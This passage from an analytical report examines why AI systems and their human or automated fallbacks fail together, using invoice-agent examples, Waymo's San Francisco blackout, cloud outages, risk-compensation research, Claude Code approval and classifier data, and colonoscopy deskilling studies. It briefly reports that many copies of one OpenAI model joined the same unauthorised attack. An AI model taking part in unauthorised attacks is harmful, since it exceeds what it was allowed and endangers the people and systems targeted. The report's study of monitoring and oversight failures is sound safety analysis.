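Acting alike can sometimes help. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single asset, in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The AI traders saw a noisy estimate of the asset's true value. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to that value as the number of AI traders grew. Their agreement helped because the information they had in common was roughly right.

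The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary in every round, which claimed the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value grew to five to seven times the gap that random traders alone produced. One of the three models now traded in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

A real market has many assets, and its traders can learn from losses or find other sources of information. The false commentary was also unanimous and told the traders what to do. Each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mix of models would have resisted better. Different models might well have made the same mistake, because they would all have read the same commentary. The invoice company has a similar weakness if both of its models trust one supplier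 register.

### The objection about baselines

Any claim that models fail together "too often" compares them with a baseline for how often they should. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the conclusion can depend almost entirely on which baseline is chosen. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticising his own earlier method.

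Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs shows how much the baseline can matter. In the earlier example, two programs failed on the same 0.1% of invoices. That is ten times the 0.01% expected from their accuracy alone. Once the baseline also accounts for which invoices are hard, the expected rate rises to 0.1%, so there are no excess shared failures.

Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with a method that psychologists use to score exams:

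chance of a right answer = F(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and F is a function that converts any number into a probability. They applied this to data from the same two leaderboards. On HELM, most of the apparent correlation vanished, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some correlation remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models and what they had built them from.

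The method can also hide real similarity, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated because their shared mistakes made the questions look hard. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of shared failures as independent.

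The objection seriously weakens some of the conclusions above. Kim and colleagues found that models agree on wrong answers much more than chance would predict, but this may mostly show that some wrong answers are tempting, so it is poor evidence that the models have become alike. The objection also applies to the variance floor, because Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap. Two sensible traders who both reacted to volatility or an analyst's warning would still look correlated by this measure. The estimates of how many independent models a group is equivalent to would also rise if the calculation allowed for question difficulty. The change that Begin and colleagues found after preference optimisation is somewhat less affected, because they compared the same model before and after on the same kind of questions.

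But many of the results don't depend on a baseline for how often independent systems would fail together. Groups of three programs written by AI agents failed 131 times per million inputs. Fifteen models voting on Colombian law did worse than the best of them, and forty copies of Llama did no better than one. Buyers care about results like these because if both models misread an invoice, the company pays the wrong amount, whether the cause was similar training or a smudged page.

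The company's next step depends on why the models fail together. If the models are alike, the company should look for a different kind of model. If the invoices are hard, a different model will help less, and the company might do better to ask suppliers for electronic files.

### What to measure before buying a second model

A buyer can usefully compare a safeguard with whatever else the same money could buy. Suppose the company has 10,000 past invoices with known correct payments, and its agent gets 100 of them wrong. The company can run each possible second safeguard on all of them and count how many of the agent's errors get through and how many good invoices the safeguard stops. The table uses invented results and the earlier costs of €400 for a wrong payment and €4 for a check by the clerk.

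| Second safeguard | Agent's errors that get through | Good invoices stopped | Cost of errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | €40,000 |
| Another copy of the agent | 80 | 100 | €32,480 |
| Register check | 60 | 20 | €24,240 |
| Another vendor's model | 45 | 200 | €19,020 |

If the other vendor's model is wrong on 1% of invoices overall and fails independently of the agent, it should let through about one of the agent's 100 errors. It actually lets through 45. It is still the best choice in the table if it costs at most €5,220 more to run than the register check. If the company is considering using both, it should count the errors that get past both rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

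The test should use the agent's own errors, because mistakes planted by testers may be easier to catch. Ghanem's ratio is meant to reveal this difference. People or bank records should establish the correct payments, because another model may make the same mistakes as the agent and approve them.

The company also needs enough errors to estimate the share that get through. If 45 of 100 errors get through, the true share is probably between 35% and 55%. If five of only ten get through, it could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. An agent that is wrong on 1% of invoices makes ten errors in 1,000, so a small company would have to pool its records with other companies' or ask the vendor for results on similar invoices.

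Past invoices may contain few deliberate attacks, so the company should add false information that both models will read, such as a forged entry in a copy of the supplier register. It should repeat the whole test whenever either vendor replaces its model, since a more accurate second model could still miss more of the agent's errors.

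## Do fallbacks hold when many deployments fail at once?

If the second model misses the same errors as the first, the company has to rely on its fallback, the clerk. At the confidence cut-off of 0.99, the clerk checks about 12 of the 40 invoices that arrive on an ordinary day, which takes two hours at ten minutes each. If the agent stops, the clerk has to check all 40, which takes six hours and forty minutes. The company can manage that if the clerk drops everything else. But if the agent paid wrong amounts before it stopped, the company also needs its bank to recall payments and the agent's supplier to explain the fault, and every other company with the same agent may need the same help that morning.

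### How one cause reaches many deployments

The most obvious reason many deployments might fail at once is that they share a model. For example, a new invoice template could mislead every copy of the same agent. In August 2026, METR reported that many copies of one OpenAI model had joined the same unauthorised attack.

An update can also carry a new fault to everybody at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not run long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks needed technicians on the same day. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this kind of update.

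Competing products may depend on the same supplier. ChatGPT and Claude both used Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file spread through Cloudflare's network and disrupted both products for hours, so a business that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. The two also failed together in a later outage, and Mathrubhumi noted that users have fewer practical fallbacks when several large providers have problems at the same time.

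Storms and power cuts can affect many deployments that have no supplier in common. So can misleading information, such as a forged notice of new bank details that thieves send to the AI agents of thousands of companies.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1.09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, when about 130,000 customers were without power, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

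Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car usually does this by itself, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first few hours of this one. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service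 and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, some of them because of ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times (SFCTA, 2026). It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

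According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, so crews who needed a car moved had trouble getting through. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggests that he did not immediately hear that Waymo had suspended the service. At about 8.24 p.m. he was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

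Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote workers on duty worldwide at about 70 at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Two weeks later, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio. The number on duty on the night of the blackout may have been different. About half of the workers are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Their distance from San Francisco protects them from a power cut there but not from a surge of requests.

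### Twenty workers for 800 cars

A simple calculation shows how a fallback that is adequate every normal day can fail within minutes. The average number of remote workers a fleet needs is

workers needed = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote workers. If each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes one minute, about 13 workers are busy on average. If the cars ask independently, the standard deviation is about √13.3, or 3.7, so 20 workers are nearly always enough.

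Then the traffic lights fail, and each car requests help six times an hour. The company receives 4,800 requests an hour and can answer 1,200. At that rate, 3,600 requests would be waiting after an hour, and the latest would take three hours to reach a worker.

With real cars the queue would be shorter, because a car waiting for an answer does not reach another dark signal. The number of moving cars falls until they send only as many requests as the staff can answer, which happens at 1,200 ÷ 6, or 200 cars. The other 600 stand still, for half an hour each on average. After ten minutes, about 380 cars have stopped.

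| Requests per car per hour | Workers needed | Cars standing still with 20 workers | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 160 | 700 | 35 minutes |

The limit is 1.5 requests per car per hour. Well below that, hardly any car has to wait, so the company learns little on normal days about what will happen above the limit.

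A growing company can move closer to overload without noticing. A fleet of 8,000 cars needs 133 workers on average. Because independent requests largely even out, about 155 workers would protect it against ordinary variation as well as 20 protected the smaller fleet. But a 16% rise in requests from every car would overload the 155 workers, while it would have taken a 50% rise to overload the 20.

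### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's main changes were to add an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and to let staff mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

An early alert helps because the company can park cars before they get stuck. In the invented example, the company could order 600 of the 800 cars to pull over as soon as requests rose. As in the table, 200 cars would keep moving, but the others would be at the kerb instead of in junctions. The second change would have to cut requests from six per car per hour to less than 1.5 to keep all 800 cars moving with 20 workers. It also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added for safety.

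Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he attributes it to how Waymo managed its operations when many cars needed help at once. That seems right, because Waymo had programmed its cars to cross intersections with dark traffic lights but had not prepared for so many simultaneous requests for help.

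In a Reuters report that Cyprus Mail carried, Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules on remote operations, including a requirement for backup staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Both thought companies should need more permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking.

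California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to its summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet when safety requires it. The rules set standards for the qualifications and training of remote workers, but the summary includes no minimum number of them.

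The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, Waymo cars added to heavy traffic after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Human drivers gradually realised that the line was not moving and overtook it. The traffic lights were working this time, so an alert about dark signals would not have helped.

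Lurie then asked the state for proof that robotaxi fleets could handle large incidents. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes his letter, which cites reports that the manual override for emergency workers had not worked as designed. If those reports are right, the override was another fallback that failed when the cars did.

The CPUC asked Waymo in May how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and approved a large expansion of its service in August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in its objection because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the objection was outside the scope of the review because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads.

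### When users of one AI service turn to another

AI services can run out of spare capacity in the same way as Waymo's remote workers. Suppose n providers of equal size each use a share u of their capacity. If one fails and all its users move to the others, each of the others needs a share of

u × n ÷ (n − 1)

If three equal-sized providers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two would rise to 90% and could handle the load. If they each started at 80%, the remaining two would need 120% of their capacity, so they would have to turn users away or would fail too.

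The calculation is less favourable if the largest provider fails. Suppose it handles 60% of all requests, and its smaller rivals handle the other 40% at 70% of their capacity. Their spare capacity is about 17% of all requests, enough for less than a third of the displaced requests. Software that automatically retries failed requests makes the overload worse. If it retries each one three times, the load can quadruple.

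The evidence that an outage at one AI service has caused its alternatives to fail is suggestive but incomplete. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that searches for alternatives surged when ChatGPT had problems for more than ten hours, but it does not report that the alternatives failed. The closest case came in March 2026, when Claude went down under what Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes as surging popularity. Many people were leaving ChatGPT at the time because of a boycott over OpenAI's work with the US military, not because ChatGPT had failed.

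An outage can send users to a rival within minutes, rather than over several days as a boycott does, though many users wait for the outage to end. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* found that disruption at Claude clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models, which gives some support to the concern that a sudden influx of users could overload a provider. A company that plans to switch providers in an emergency should therefore ask how much capacity the second provider has reserved for it.

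### Monoculture across organisations

Some researchers think the underlying problem is monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model or on models built from the same parts. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed employers that can either judge applicants themselves or use a shared algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less accurate judgements would.

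In an invented example, two companies each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is much better than the others. The companies pick in random order. Each company can interview the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both.

| | Ranks the best candidate first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own interviews | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The shared algorithm | 70% | 15% | 15% |

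If both companies use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the best candidate 85% of the time. If they hold independent interviews instead, the company that picks first chooses the best candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other company prefers her to the remaining candidate 70% of the time. One of the two companies therefore hires her 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

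Yet each company does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival interviews, switching to the algorithm raises a company's chance of hiring the best candidate from 44% to 50.5%. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 40.5% to 42.5%. Both companies therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it would have if both interviewed.

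*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. The researchers divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If all three actually reject one in 50, the ratio is 20.

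Shared training data reliably raised this ratio in their experiments on three datasets. Shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model than when they retrained the model itself. Two companies that build on the same model may therefore get some diversity from how they adapt it.

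Adaptation cannot supply information that the shared data lack. Cohen and colleagues consider a rare group that makes up a share p of the population. A training set of n examples has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including nobody from that group. If one invoice in 1,000 comes from a certain kind of supplier, a set of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing none. If five vendors train on that same set, the chance that none of them has trained on such an invoice is still 37%. If each collects its own set, the chance falls to 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%.

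Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed, though perhaps different people. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination. They accept that diverse algorithms use information better when the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of them, but a much better shared algorithm can outperform them. If the one in the example ranked the best candidate first 80% of the time and second 12% of the time, two companies using it would hire her 92% of the time, compared with 88% from interviews. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared system combining many algorithms could do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, although it may not be practical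 to build.

This is a good reply about hiring, but it does not settle the question for fallbacks, because the number of deployments that fail can vary from day to day even though the number of jobs may be fixed. Suppose 500 companies use different invoice agents, and each agent fails on four days a year, independently of the others. On an average day, about five or six companies need outside help. If they all switch to one better agent that fails on only two days a year, total failures halve, but all 500 companies need help on the same two days. If consultants and temporary clerks can help only 20 companies a day, 480 will get no help on each of those days, whereas before the switch companies would almost never have had to wait. Whether the better agent is worth having depends on how much harm a failure does when a company gets no help.

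### Remedies and what they cost

Staggered updates limit how many deployments a new fault can reach. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. Staggering delays security updates, however, and attackers may exploit a weakness in the meantime. It also doesn't protect against failures that updates don't cause, such as power cuts.

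Reserved capacity protects against a wider range of causes but is expensive. The company with 800 cars would need 80 remote workers instead of 20 to handle the blackout, and most of them would have little to do on other days. It could train office staff to help in emergencies, but people who rarely do the job may give bad advice. Robotaxi companies claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

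Companies could save money by sharing a reserve, as long as they do not all need it at once. A consultancy that promises the same ten emergency clerks to fifty companies can keep its promise when one company's server breaks, but not when all fifty are using the same faulty agent.

A local fallback avoids the queue. A car that can pull over by itself reaches a minimal risk condition without waiting for a remote worker, and a company with its own clerk and an up-to-date list of suppliers can keep paying invoices if its AI provider fails. But local fallbacks are often slower or less capable than what they replace, and the company has to maintain and practise them.

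Operators can also suspend service before a predicted hazard arrives. In November 2026 Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). This is probably the surest way to prevent a mass stoppage, but it leaves passengers without a ride, which does more harm as more people depend on the service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, warned in an interview with ABC7 San Francisco that cities cannot rely on pauses permanently, because hospital staff and night workers still have to travel.

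Regulators could limit how much of an industry depends on one model supplier, but this might force some companies to use a worse model, a drawback that follows from Hedden and Raghavan's argument. Even with such a limit, the permitted suppliers could all fail at once if they used the same cloud or network company.

Financial regulators have done more than most to examine dependence on shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess whether they depend too heavily on any of them, and plan how to leave those that support critical functions. EU supervisors also directly oversee the most important suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the UK, banks and insurers must set a limit on tolerable disruption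 to each important service. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

Rules like these mostly test one firm at a time, so fifty banks could each pass by naming the same backup. A sector-wide stress test would make them all use their fallbacks at the same time. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. Two months before the robotaxi blackout, a paper co-authored by the law professor Matthew Wansley recommended that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies instead of waiting for a real one, according to Smart Cities Dive.

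A useful exercise for AI services would assume that the largest provider is down for a working day. Each firm would state which other model, staff and outside help it would use, and the organisers would add up the demand for each. Providers and consultancies would have to disclose their spare capacity, which they may regard as a trade secret. The exercise would also take staff time and cover only the scenarios its organisers thought of. But demand for remote help rises in a similar way whether driverless cars are confused by a blackout, a flood or a parade. An exercise that found too few staff for one of these would therefore help a company prepare for the others.

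## Do safety margins make people careless?

An exercise can show whether a company has enough people to run its fallback, but not whether they pay attention on an ordinary day. Critics of margins and backups argue that people who feel protected are less careful, which uses up some of the protection. These critics usually mean one of three responses to protection, each of which needs its own test.

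| Response | Example at the invoice company | Test |
|---|---|---|
| People watch less | The clerk skims invoices that a second model has approved | Plant wrong invoices, and compare the share the clerk catches with and without the second model |
| People take more risk | Staff give the agent invoices they would once have kept from it | Compare the number and kind of invoices, and everyone's losses, before and after |
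| The organisation spends the margin on speed or savings | Managers raise the €10,000 cap after a quiet year | List every change to limits and staffing, and check whether new evidence justified it |

Sagan warns about the first two responses when he writes of guards who relax and managers who trust a backup. People can also lose a skill because they no longer practise it, however careful they are.

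### When more failures are worth it

A safeguard that makes each task safer can still lead to more failures, because people may do the task more often. Suppose the invoice agent pays 10,000 invoices a year and gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. A new check halves the error rate to 0.5%, and the company responds by giving the agent 30,000 invoices a year. The agent now makes 150 wrong payments a year, up from 100.

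The company may still be better off. Let v be what it saves each time the agent pays an invoice, before counting errors, and L the cost of a wrong payment. If the error rate falls from p to q while use grows k times, the change is worthwhile when

v > L × (kq − p) ÷ (k − 1)

If L is €400, this is 400 × (0.015 − 0.01) ÷ 2, or €1. The agent replaces a clerk's check that costs €4, so the company gains easily.

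The figure of 150 also leaves out any errors clerks made before the agent took over their invoices. If clerks used to pay the other 20,000 invoices and got 1.5% of them wrong, they made 300 wrong payments a year, and the company's total has fallen from 400 to 150. The total would have risen only if the additional invoices were new business.

The calculation is less reassuring when someone else bears the loss. A supplier who waits two months for a missing payment gets no share of the €4. And if a single failure could ruin the company, tripling the number of chances for one may not be worth it, however much it saves.

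### Drivers, belts and brakes

Most of the evidence on risk-taking comes from road safety. In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts and other protective features in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman compared actual road deaths with an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. He found no benefit, as he recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he attributed this to drivers taking more risks in response. Robertson, a critic, writes in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

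Peltzman's result depended on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and other economists got different answers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some additional risk-taking, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no additional risk-taking.

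Researchers in Munich avoided the need for such an estimate by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. They counted accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had different kinds of crashes but about the same number overall. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* attributes the lack of a reduction to less cautious driving and identifies six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. This is the best evidence that drivers fully compensate for a safety measure, although it concerns professional drivers in one city.

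Seat belts, by contrast, do not seem to have made drivers more reckless. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on belt use from every US jurisdiction. They found no significant evidence that more pedestrians and cyclists died where belt use rose, as would be expected if belts made drivers reckless. Belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. FORRT's catalogue entry for the paper lists a successful 2023 replication, which linked the stricter kind of belt law to 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

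So compensation can cancel a safety measure or hardly matter, and nobody has a reliable way to predict which. One plausible explanation is that drivers compensate more for protection they notice, and they feel better brakes every time they slow down but notice a belt's protection only in a crash. Formula One drivers don't fit this explanation. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that they became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that they responded more strongly to changes that made a crash easier to survive. Racing gave them an unusually strong reason to use the added safety to go faster. A finance department under orders to clear a backlog may have a similar incentive, and an undo button, like crash protection, makes a mistake less harmful after it happens.

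### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is psychologists' term for reduced monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that it occurs when other work competes for people's attention.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they did well in both conditions. Experts also become complacent, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

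Watching less is sometimes reasonable, though. At the company's usual costs, checking an invoice is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 1%, so a clerk can sensibly stop checking invoices with an error rate of 0.5%. He is complacent if he also stops checking the ones that are likely to be wrong.

Complacency can turn a safeguard into a net loss only under certain conditions. Suppose the clerk catches a share h of errors before the company adds a safeguard and h′ afterwards, and the safeguard catches a share c. If the clerk and the safeguard miss errors independently, the safeguard makes things worse when

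(1 − c) × (1 − h′) > 1 − h

Say the clerk used to catch 80% of errors, and the company adds a model that catches 90%. If the clerk stays alert, 2% get past both. If he relaxes and catches only 20%, 8% get through, which is four times what the company expected but still much better than the 20% that got through before. Even if he stops looking, only 10% get through. But if the new safeguard is a register check that catches 40%, and the clerk relaxes from 80% to 50%, the share that gets through rises from 20% to 30%.

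A safeguard that makes people careless can therefore make things worse if it is weak and people overrate it, or if it is strong but fails. It can't do so while it is working and catching more errors than the person used to catch.

### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, at the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action, but users could turn this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

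Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners.

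Interruption rates alone can't show whether people become careless, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose 10% of a beginner's turns go wrong and she interrupts half of those, or 5% of all her turns. If an expert sets harder tasks, 30% of his turns might go wrong. If he interrupts three in ten of those, he interrupts 9% of all his turns, more than the beginner, but misses 70% of the problems while she misses 50%. Anthropic did find that people interrupt more on complex tasks. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

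Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a more direct test, which used planted faults. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

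Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. The planted commands are much better evidence. But the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, and people would probably be more careful with their own files. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also be because testers who click quickly get through more requests.

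Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approvals with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because users who aren't interrupted get more work done, but that interest can't easily explain such a large gap.

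By the same figures, adding these testers to the classifier as a second safeguard would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, the cases that one safeguard missed were harder than average for the other.

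After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user, so the fallback is the same manual approval that performed so badly in the experiment. Users may be more alert after a series of blocks than after clicking "approve" fifty times, but the experiment didn't test this. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people read what they approve when they have a few real decisions to make.

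### The colonoscopy study

A person can also serve as a fallback only if they can still do the job. The main evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

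In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

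But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, and some of that pattern would be expected by chance.

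Lost skill may not fully explain the decline, because detection was also lower when doctors had the AI switched on. In the months after its introduction, they found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before. Either the AI didn't make up for the doctors' lost skill, or the patients had changed. In a published reply to letters about the study, its lead researchers called it "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

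A later Norwegian trial tested for the effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It used a slightly different measure from the Polish study, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

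| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, and after adjustment neither group did significantly better or worse once it was removed than before it was introduced. However, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times what they had been before, with 95% confidence. Their detection rate was 28.3% before AI, so the rate afterward could have been anywhere from about 23% to about 31%. The data on the less experienced doctors are also limited, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

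The two studies suggest that deskilling is possible but don't prove it. Deskilling would matter a great deal for fallbacks, because organisations usually plan them assuming that staff can still do what they did before. If the fall in the Polish study was real, and the AI failed for long enough to affect 1,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 224 of them instead of 284. At the invoice company, a clerk who has lost practice might need fifteen minutes per invoice instead of ten, so a day's 40 invoices would take him ten hours, which is more than a working day.

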